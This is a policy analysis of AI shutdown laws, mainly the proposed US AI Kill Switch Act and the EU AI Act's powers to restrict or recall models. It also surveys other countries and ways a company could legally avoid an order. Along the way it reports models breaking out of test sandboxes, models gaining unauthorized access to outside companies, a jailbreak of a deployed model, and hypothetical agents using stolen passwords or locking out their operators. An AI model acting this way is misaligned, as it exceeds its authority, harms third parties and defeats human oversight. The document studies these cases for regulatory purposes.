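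The department would also have to show that one of the four incidents had occurred. Loss of control is the closest. Thierer, the bill's critic at the R Street Institute, told Reason that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it", and on that view the models pursued OpenAI's own goal by means that OpenAI hadn't intended. The department could argue that breaking out of a sandbox alters a safety restriction, which is one of the examples in the definition. It could probably defend an order, but OpenAI would have a respectable case against it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) still listed whether the bill covers such an incident as an open question in late November.

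The order might also not have covered the more dangerous of the two models OpenAI used together, an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The bill applies to companies because they offer a system to others, and nobody outside OpenAI could buy the unreleased model.

Even with clearer definitions, the order would most likely have come too late. A company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and the models were loose for four days. Moran's other bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require a report within seven days, which is still longer than the breach lasted, and would give the Commerce Department 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents.

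Anthropic's incidents are harder to fit under the bill. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. The models didn't break out of anything; the op-ed blames a vendor that gave them internet access they should not have had. An environment with an open path to the internet is hardly controlled, so the exercise may not meet the bill's definition of red-teaming, but it was surely structured testing. If the models took the three companies for part of the exercise, they were also pursuing the goal Anthropic had set, against the wrong targets. Anthropic found the cases only in a later review, when there was nothing left to stop, so a duty to configure tests properly would have helped more than any kill switch.

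The definitions work better for a system in ordinary use. Suppose a hospital's billing agent, while checking a patient's coverage, finds an employee's password and signs in to a Medicare portal without permission. No test is under way, and an order for loss of control requires no deaths or damage. The bill's examples of loss of control include behavior contrary to the developer's or operator's instructions in a high-stakes setting. If those instructions prohibited using other people's passwords, an order would probably be lawful, although the company could again argue that the goal was legitimate and only the method was wrong. A proportionate order might suspend that agent's account, or all automated sign-ins to government portals, and leave the model running for everyone else.

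The sponsors' claim about the June jailbreak is wrong as far as the emergency power goes, because the jailbreak clearly falls outside that power. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model did what they asked. It hid nothing, resisted no shutdown and caused no known damage, and the researchers' work looks like red-teaming. If a criminal had used the same technique and caused $100 million in damage, the Secretary could have acted, but only afterward. The bill would have ensured that Anthropic could block the dangerous requests, which it already could, but would not have let the government require Anthropic to block them.

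### Objections to a mandatory kill switch

A group of lawyers and technologists argues in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) that a mandatory switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. A tool that can stop a system that airports or power companies depend on is an obvious target for an enemy. According to Reason magazine, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because it would have created a single point of failure.

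Under this bill, the company keeps control of the switch, so an attacker who broke into the department's network would find no way to shut down a model from there. Companies that host models can already turn them off, as Anthropic did in June, and an attacker can already try to hijack that ability. The bill would add subtler risks. Someone could forge an order, which a company could guard against by calling the department back on a known number. An attacker might also provoke an incident to get the government to shut down a model that hospitals rely on. The graduated measures are the best protection against that, which is a reason to make them mandatory.

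The objection is much stronger against ControlAI's proposal, which would give governments infrastructure for stopping several companies' systems at once, and possibly an international switch as well. A shared mechanism would save time if many systems failed together, but a single intruder could also use it to turn off much of the industry.

Thierer expects a different problem, "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop competing to exceed it. He also points out that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. The article in Reason compares AI with commercial drones, an industry in which, it argues, years of approvals and paperwork let China overtake the United States.

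Supporters of the bill, including Lieu, answer that current law sets no minimum. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the requirement to brakes, which allow cars to go fast, and predicts that developers able to stop their agents will win customers that others can't. Neither side offers much evidence about AI companies. The burden is probably small for a company that hosts its models, since it needs most of these abilities to run the service anyway. The comparison with drone approvals is weak because the bill doesn't require permission to launch anything. Thierer's point about minimum standards is stronger. A company could satisfy a duty to "maintain" a capability with a tool it has never tried under load, and customers might trust the tool more because it met a legal standard. Regular drills, with results that CISA could inspect, would remove most of the problem.

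Critics also doubt that an order could help in a fast emergency. Someone has to notice the incident and tell CISA, the Secretary has to consult two other officials and make a determination, and the company has to work out what to switch off. At best this would take hours. The *Washington Examiner* article describes a hypothetical system that has already grounded air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. An order to the company would then achieve nothing, because its engineers couldn't log in.

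But the bill doesn't require the company to wait for an order. The company's engineers could act in the first minute, and the standing duty is meant to ensure that they are able to. A rule could also require a shutdown path that the model can't reach, such as a separate control for the network or the power supply. The order is for slower cases, in which a company disputes the danger or is unwilling to turn off its main product. The Hugging Face breach lasted four days, which would have been long enough for an order if anyone had raised the alarm on the first day.

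Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, considers the discussion premature. He told NBC that AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist shutdown, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). He would require monitoring instead. If Gates is right that companies can still stop their systems, a switch would work for now, so his point is a poor reason not to require one. He is right that a switch is of little use without monitoring, because nobody stops a system they believe is behaving normally. The bill requires companies to report incidents but not to look for them, so adding a monitoring requirement would improve it.

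### Other American shutdown bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they started training a model that cost more than $100 million. The duty would have covered training, which H.R. 9917 doesn't mention, as well as use. It would also have covered modified copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

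By late 2026 Newsom had gone further than the bill he rejected. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin, a podcast host who favors strict rules, says the governor recommended that the state be able to order a model's shutdown in an emergency, and that companies build switches their own AI systems can't compromise. These are recommendations to a legislature that returns on December 7, though the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Wiblin thinks California matters more than Congress here because a president can't veto its laws.

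Anthropic has shared its own draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. In the nerve agent example, H.R. 9917 would give the Secretary no power because no incident has occurred. Anthropic's draft would let the government act before any harm, but as Baker Botts describes it, the draft doesn't cover chemical weapons. For a biological weapon, the government could go to court at once, but it would have to persuade a judge before the model was halted. Anthropic has an interest in making an order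 against itself difficult, but after the June order it also has a fair reason to want a judge involved.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, instead of preparing to stop it. Casar argues in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that nobody should build AI too powerful for humans to control. If a system could defeat its operators, a law requiring them to keep an off switch would not help, so his position answers the passwords scenario better than H.R. 9917 does. But a ban requires officials to recognize such a system before anyone finishes it, and it would not cover today's models, which caused the incidents of 2026.

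Other proposals are narrower. In September the Senate blocked Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to install a way for humans to shut a system down. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for identifying AI agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them and revoking their access. Those standards could let a hospital or bank shut out a misbehaving agent without help from its developer.

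On November 19, two Democrats and a Republican proposed a broader plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The plan is an outline without statutory wording, so companies can't yet tell what they would have to do.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that Congress could pass the bill before the session ends on January 3, but that looks unlikely. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that lawmakers were discussing a kill switch among other ideas but had no clear consensus on what a final law would contain.

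If the bill lapses, its sponsors will be better placed to try again. House Democrats elected Lieu as caucus chair on November 18, which puts him in the leadership of the new majority. Moran co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that it already has more than two dozen members from both parties.

President Trump is the larger obstacle. He prefers to let the industry police itself, and before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues count 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats, so supporters would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some signs that kill switches could attract majorities that large, though he admits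 that the evidence is less clear than for measures such as chip export controls. The Senate's treatment of Kennedy's bill in September is a reason for doubt, but that vote came before the election.

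## Powers to restrict or withdraw AI systems outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act lets officials order a company to take an advanced AI model off the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to use this power against general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. These models can perform many different tasks, and they include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies that provide the most capable of them must also address "systemic risks", which include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

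The Commission enforces these rules itself, through its AI Office, rather than through the 27 member states. The rules bind a model's provider, usually its developer, once it places the model on the EU market. They apply wherever the provider is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply, according to EUbusiness. Claude Fable 5 and other recent models get no such delay.

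### From a request for documents to a recall

The European Commission's mildest power under the EU AI Act is to demand information. *Article 91* lets it require a provider to hand over the documents the Act obliges the provider to write, and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a violation first.

If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office may test the model itself under *Article 92*. It may also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It must first consult a board of the member states' representatives, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

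The European Commission's procedural regulation from July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), describes how far this access can go. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, since a provider could otherwise read the test questions and train the model to pass them. Under the American FRONTIER Act, by comparison, a developer would choose and pay its own verifier.

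The duty to grant access falls on the provider. In the insurer's case, Anthropic could supply the weights, but it would need AWS's help to show how the model runs on Bedrock.

*Article 93* lets the Commission go beyond inspection. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may request that a provider comply with the Act's general duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A restriction might, for example, limit a model to vetted businesses. The Commission may request that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU. Read literally, the text lets the Commission request withdrawal, a more severe measure, without that finding. The EU's courts would probably reject that reading because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

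The Commission can act before anyone is hurt. The AI Kill Switch Act would give officials no power in the nerve agent example, but the Commission could evaluate the model, demand better filters and, if the provider refused, withdraw the model.

The AI Office may also negotiate with a provider before it demands anything. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, which companies often settle by promising to change their behavior. A published decision of this kind in June would have shown which of Anthropic's promises were conditions for restoring Fable 5.

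A provider normally gets at least ten working days to comment before the Commission imposes a measure, though the Commission can skip the comment period in an emergency. An evaluation could take weeks or months.

The July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It also needs a "prima facie finding" of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. This finding should be easy to make for a dangerous model, since failing to assess and reduce a systemic risk is itself an infringement.

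The regulation sets no end date for interim measures, which was also a fault of the June export order. A provider could also argue that the Commission had no right to give itself this power, a question no court has decided. The Act required it to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards", but Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, expressly allows them. The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and the regulation only lets it do so faster.

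### What a refusal would cost

Under Article 93 the Commission makes a "request", but *Article 101* allows it to fine a provider that ignores one. It may also fine a provider that breaks the Act's other rules, gives misleading information or refuses access to a model. In each case it has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

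For every larger company, the maximum fine is about 11 days' revenue. If the company with €20 billion in turnover earned a fifth of it in Europe, about 55 days of European sales would cover the full €600 million fine. Paying might then be cheaper than withdrawing the model. The Kill Switch bill's fine of $20 million a day would reach a similar total in little more than a month and keep growing. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for calculating penalties, but it doesn't clearly give the Commission the power to impose them. A provider that kept refusing would risk another fine, though, and few companies would want to openly defy the EU for long.

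Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider could also ask the EU courts to annul a withdrawal order, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime unless the judges suspended it.

### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission has so far used only its power to ask for information. It sent the first requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, which was a Saturday. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went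 to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a proper summary of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but didn't name the companies.

The Commission then turned to the summer's break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about their incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

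On November 6 the Commission sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen, quoted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), said that the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that AI companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission can't learn about incidents by sending formal requests to a company that hasn't noticed them.

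Formal proceedings may follow in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any case would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, because the summer's break-ins happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore treats it as an open question whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Bloomberg's sources argue that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. That argument is stronger for a model that customers could already buy than for the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach. The Commission couldn't have withdrawn the unreleased model, because it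 had never been on the market.

The AI Office may not have enough staff for many such cases. Christoph describes the unit for the riskiest models as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission's record with online platforms also suggests that enforcement would be slow. It opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of gaining its powers under the Digital Services Act, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

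### High-risk systems and the stop button

The AI Act also requires a stop button or similar procedure for "high-risk" systems, which are AI systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Under *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it while it is in use and bring it to a halt in a safe state. These overseers are not officials and usually work for the deployer, the organization that uses the system. For software that controls the pressure in a gas network, a safe state might mean holding the valves where they are and alerting an engineer, because cutting the power could be dangerous.

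The insurer's chat assistant probably isn't high-risk if it only explains policies. But a system that sets the price of someone's health insurance is high-risk, so the insurer's staff would need a way to stop it, though this wouldn't stop the underlying model.

National authorities in the EU have a separate power to order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system, normally within 15 working days. If the company refuses, the authority can ban the system in its own country, though the other member states and the Commission can object. The AI Office takes over from the national authorities where one company provides both the model and the system built on it. In those cases, its officials can also inspect the company's premises and interview people there, according to Mondaq.

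The stop button isn't mandatory yet because the EU has postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay doesn't affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

The same amendments included a ban that took effect sooner, on December 2, 2026. No one may sell or use AI systems in the EU that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, more than twice the percentage for a frontier developer that ignores a withdrawal order. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day of the ban, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask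 Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about such apps. App stores can remove an app even if its developer ignores the Commission.

### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. If the science ministry suspects a violation, its officials can demand records and enter a company's premises. If they find one, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it, but this power may not extend to the system itself. For example, if a developer had failed to assess the risks of a very large model, the ministry could order the assessment, but it is less clear whether it could order the developer to switch the model off until then. The ministry would have no grounds for an order if a model was dangerous but broke no rule.

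The maximum fine for disobeying a Korean order is 30 million won, about $20,000. A company with annual revenue of €20 billion takes in that much in about half a minute. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year. A large foreign developer that obeyed would probably do so to protect its reputation and its other business in Korea.

China's powers are broader and its officials use them more often. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a provider breaks them and no other law sets a punishment, the authorities can issue a warning or order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The rules also give the government power to direct providers, who must stop generating illegal content when they discover it and retrain the model to prevent it.

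The 2023 rules also let the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, have Chinese network companies block a foreign service that doesn't comply, so the regulator doesn't need the foreign company's cooperation. In the first months of a campaign that began in April 2025, the regulator reported action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. Most were presumably small, so the figure shows how readily the regulator acts but not how it would treat one of the country's leading developers.

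China has also begun to plan for AI emergencies. In early 2025 its national emergency plan listed AI security among the risks to prepare for. A non-binding safety framework later that year discussed loss of control and the need for people to be able to intervene. Neither document creates a specific power to shut down a model, but the government may not need one. The Cybersecurity Law already lets it restrict network communications in an area during a major security incident, with the approval of the State Council, the country's cabinet. Such a restriction could cut off an AI service along with everything else online in that area.

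The United Kingdom has no general power to order an AI system shut down. Its regulators can act only within their own fields. For example, the privacy regulator can order a company to stop using personal data, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to make internet providers block certain services that break online-safety law. Neither regulator could easily stop a model that helps people write cyberattacks.

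In a serious emergency, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make temporary regulations that do almost anything an act of Parliament could, if existing law is inadequate and the need is urgent. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The government didn't use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so using it against a single company would be an extraordinary step. But ministers could presumably use it against a model that was about to cause great harm.

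The closest British proposal is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. As introduced, it would let ministers give directions to regulated companies to protect national security, and extend regulation to large data centers. The bill addresses threats to networks and computer systems, so ministers could use it more easily against an attack on a data center than against a dangerous model running there. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to impose binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by the fall of 2026 its government had introduced no bill to do so.

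### When regulators did stop an AI service

Regulators used older laws on privacy and online content to stop AI services in several countries before the EU's new powers took effect.

| Service and authority | Legal basis | Time to take effect | How it ended | How users could still reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: Italian privacy authority, March 2023 | EU privacy law | About a day | Service returned on April 28 | VPN |
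| DeepSeek: Italian privacy authority, January 2025 | EU privacy law | App left Italian stores the day before the order | Order had no end date | Website, installed apps |
| DeepSeek: South Korean privacy commission, February 2025 | Korean privacy law | App left stores on an agreed date | Downloads resumed on April 28 | Website, installed apps |
| Grok: Indonesian communications ministry, January 2026 | Rules on online services | Same day | Access returned on February 1, on conditions | VPN |

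(A VPN, or virtual private network, sends a user's traffic through another country, so that the user appears to be there.)

Italy's data protection authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on people's personal data and didn't check users' ages. It ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI couldn't run ChatGPT for them without that data, so it blocked access from Italy, although the authority hadn't ordered it to turn the service off. OpenAI got the service back online by adding an age check, a clearer privacy notice and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal.

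The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky found in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians searched more for tools that get around blocks and used one of them, Tor, more. The timing suggests that many programmers regained access to ChatGPT within days, although some may have switched to other tools or caught up on their work.

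DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, told the Italian authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. According to press reports, its website still worked there after the order. But in South Korea, DeepSeek admitted neglecting local privacy law, suspended downloads, and returned with changes after about ten weeks. These cases and OpenAI's quick compliance in 2023 suggest that an order to leave a market works best against a company that wants to return.

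Indonesia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Malaysia did the same a day later. Both governments had internet providers block access, so they didn't have to wait for xAI to act. They restored access within about three weeks, after the company promised or introduced new safeguards. The European Commission also opened an investigation into X over Grok the same month, Help Net Security reports.

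### Off the market but still running

All of these orders stopped a service from reaching people in one country without stopping the model from running. The AI Act mostly works this way too. It defines withdrawing an AI system as keeping it from reaching the market, and recalling one as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it for those who already have it. It doesn't define either term for a model. Customers of a hosted model have no copy to return, so a provider could satisfy a withdrawal or recall order by refusing requests from Europe. It could keep running the model on servers in Frankfurt for customers in Brazil, because the order would apply to the European market, not the servers.

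Whether a block is enough depends on the danger. The Italian authority wanted to protect the data of people in Italy, and a block achieves most of that, since the company receives no new data except from users who get around it. A block is less effective at stopping European criminals from using the model to write malware, because they know how to use a VPN. It would achieve almost nothing against an agent that has escaped its operator's control, because an agent running in Virginia can attack a hospital in Lyon whether or not anyone in France is allowed to buy the model.

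Open-weight models are even harder to withdraw. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the Italian order. Anyone in Italy with enough computing power could lawfully run R1 without sending any data to China, which would have dealt with the authority's privacy concern. But if the Commission wanted to recall an open-weight model because it was dangerous, it would have to act against the companies that host copies and determine which of them count as providers themselves because they modified the model.

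The strongest argument for market withdrawal is that it can also lead developers to change their models outside the EU. A large developer will often find it cheaper to fix one model for everyone than to maintain a separate European version or give up its European revenue. This gives the Commission influence over models that run on servers it can't control. That influence depends on the company having a lot to lose in Europe and on the problem being fixable. A developer that didn't sell in the EU, or that used its most dangerous model only internally, would lose little from a withdrawal order.

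## How an operator's changes can put a system beyond an order

A company that gives up its European customers can ignore a European withdrawal order, but few would do that. A company can also make less drastic changes, such as reorganizing itself, selling its model differently, running it somewhere else or retraining it. Any of these might end its legal duty to obey a shutdown order, or leave the duty in place but make the order useless in practice.

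Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the word "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. A company can use it to stay outside the law's scope, qualify for an exemption, or avoid the categories that carry the heaviest duties. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, for example, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to get similar plants that the rules didn't cover. The paper covers the EU AI Act, which was too new to have produced many real cases, so its predictions about AI companies are mostly untested.

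### A company just above the threshold

Ostrel is an invented company that trained its only large model with computing power worth $150 million. It runs the model on its own servers in Virginia and earns $600 million a year by selling access over the internet. In this example, Congress has passed the AI Kill Switch Act as introduced, and CISA has written the rule on shutdown capability but has not changed the bill's definitions.

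Ostrel is a "covered entity" because it operates a large enough model, offers it to others and earned more than $500 million from it last year. If it received an order today, it would have to obey, and its engineers could stop the servers within minutes.

Escape is easier for Ostrel because its revenue is only slightly above the $500 million threshold. A laboratory with revenue of $40 billion would have to split into more than 80 unrelated companies to get each one below the threshold. But a lawyer at Reed Smith quoted in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* says few companies will reach the threshold, so those near it could be a sizable share of the companies the law covers.

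### Splitting the company

Ostrel's cheapest option is to form three subsidiaries, each with $200 million of the revenue. This fails because the bill before the U.S. Congress explicitly adds the revenue of a company's affiliates to its own. Companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both, so each subsidiary counts as earning $600 million.

Splitting the company by function is slightly more likely to work, because only the revenue test mentions affiliates. The covered company must itself both operate the technology and offer it to third parties. Ostrel could put the servers in one subsidiary and the customer contracts in another, then argue that the first has no outside customers and the second doesn't operate the technology. But operating "a system that incorporates such technology" also counts, and the sales subsidiary's apps fit that description fairly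 well, so a court would probably reject the argument.

Selling through an unrelated company works much better. Suppose Ostrel keeps customers who pay it $200 million and hands the rest to a cloud provider, which runs its own copy of the model, charges those customers $400 million and pays Ostrel half. Each company now has gross revenue of $400 million from the model. Customers still pay $600 million in total, but on a straightforward reading the law covers neither company. Developers already sell models this way for ordinary commercial reasons, so officials would struggle to show that Ostrel did it to escape the law.

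The government has lost only the authority to issue an order, which would still have worked in practice because each company can stop its own copies. CISA could restore that authority by redefining a covered entity so that all the revenue a model earns counts, whoever receives it.

### Replacing the model every year

On January 1, Ostrel retires its model and moves every customer to a new one, which earned nothing in the previous calendar year. Unless the department persuades a court to count the two models together, the law does not apply to Ostrel until the following January, when it could replace the model again.

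The department has another argument if Ostrel keeps selling the old model, even to a few customers. Last year's revenue from that model would then still make Ostrel a covered entity, which must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". Whether a system is a covered technology depends only on the computing power used to develop it. On that reading, one successful model brings all of a company's large models under the law, including new ones. Ostrel could avoid this by retiring the old model completely.

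The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a single model more broadly. They count every version that the same provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model, whatever name the provider sells it under. Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns its general abilities from an enormous body of data. A drawback is that a version released today may still benefit from the delay until August 2027 if it belongs to a model that was on the market before August 2025, as the Commission acknowledges. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a version qualifies, because they would need unpublished details of the training.

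CISA could adopt the same approach to deal with renamed models, but a company that pre-trained a new model every year would still escape. Counting revenue from all of a company's large models would be simpler and cover both cases.

Ostrel might also keep its next model below the training threshold at which the law applies. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating AI at the point of use, cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to get frontier capabilities without crossing such a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, enlarge a model it already has, or use more computing power for each answer.

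The last of these is the hardest for the bill to cover. If Ostrel trained a model for $90 million and let it compute for longer on difficult questions, the model might match one that cost $150 million to train. The bill counts computing power used to develop a system, so the computing power Ostrel uses to answer customers wouldn't count. None of the threshold laws that *Beyond Training* surveys attaches a duty to inference either. CISA could add capabilities to the definition of a covered technology, since they are among the factors it has to consider.

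### Keeping the model inside the company

Ostrel now closes its service to outsiders. Its own staff use the model to draft commercial contracts, which the company sells for the same $600 million a year. The money arguably still comes from the model, but customers receive a document instead of access. The bill covers only companies that make the technology available through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar. A finished contract is none of these, so on a literal reading of the bill, Ostrel's duty ends.

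An order would be easier to carry out than before, because no outside company runs a copy and Ostrel could stop the model at once. But nobody would have the authority under this law to issue one. This gap matters because an agent working for Ostrel's own staff can break into a hospital's network as easily as one working for a customer.

If Ostrel still sold an older large model and earned enough from it, the law might also cover the internal model, under the argument about "a covered technology of such covered entity". The same argument might have applied to the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI had other large models on sale, though the exemption for testing would still have been an obstacle.

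The EU's rules cover more of what companies do internally. The European Commission treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market at least when that use is essential to a product or service for third parties in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. Ostrel's contract business would therefore fall under the AI Act if it had European clients. A model that only helped Ostrel's researchers build its successor probably would not, though that may be one of the riskier uses.

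CISA could try to close the American gap by dropping the condition about third parties. The definition of a covered entity applies "except as otherwise provided", which leaves room for such a rule. But the bill has only three conditions, and Ostrel would argue that deleting one is more than an update. Congress could make the change with much less legal risk.

### Moving the servers abroad

If Ostrel moves its servers from Virginia to Iceland, its legal position hardly changes. The definitions don't mention where a system runs, and they use US cloud prices only to measure computing power. The company and its officers are still in the United States, where a court can reach them, and engineers in Virginia can stop a server in Iceland with the same commands as before.

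Checking compliance becomes harder. The Secretary can investigate outside the United States only in ways "consistent with applicable law", so inspectors would presumably need Iceland's permission to enter the data center. They could rely on telemetry instead, but Ostrel produces it. Iceland might also object to the shutdown if its hospitals depended on the model.

Ostrel could go further and move the whole company abroad, including its incorporation, staff and bank accounts, while still selling to Americans. The bill has no exemption for foreign companies. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, but selling access to customers in Ohio is conduct inside the country. An order to cut off American users would therefore have a strong legal basis, while an order to stop inference for users in Brazil would be easier to challenge.

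Ostrel would probably comply if half of its revenue came from Americans, because it would want to keep those customers. If it had given up the American market, the department could fine it but might never collect.

The EU requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, but the bill has no such requirement. The representative gives officials a contact but cannot stop a server. CISA's rule on shutdown capability could perhaps go further and require covered companies to keep people in the United States who can carry out a shutdown themselves.

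### Publishing the weights

Suppose Ostrel publishes its weights but keeps its own service running. As long as the service earns more than $500 million a year, Ostrel remains a covered entity and must be able to stop its own servers. It is less clear whether publishing the weights is itself a violation. If "a covered technology of such covered entity" means the model wherever it runs, Ostrel loses the required ability to stop it as soon as someone else downloads a copy. If it means only the copies Ostrel runs, publication is lawful.

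The narrow reading is more likely. The broad one would in effect ban companies like Ostrel from publishing the weights of a large model, and Congress would hardly do that by implication. The bill also requires CISA to consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions, which suggests the sponsors left the matter to the agency. CISA could try to extend the duty to every published copy, but Ostrel would certainly challenge a rule that companies could obey only by keeping their weights private.

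If Ostrel then closed its own service, it would no longer operate the model and its duty would end. Forty hosting companies could take over its customers and earn $15 million each, and the law would cover none of them.

In practice, an order to Ostrel would stop only the copies on its own servers. People who hold a copy can also weaken or remove its safeguards, sometimes without meaning to, according to research cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

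Publication after an order would look very much like interference with a lawful shutdown instruction. The Secretary could probably forbid it in the order, since the bill's list of measures isn't exhaustive, and a court could enforce the ban. Nothing in the bill clearly prevents publication before any incident.

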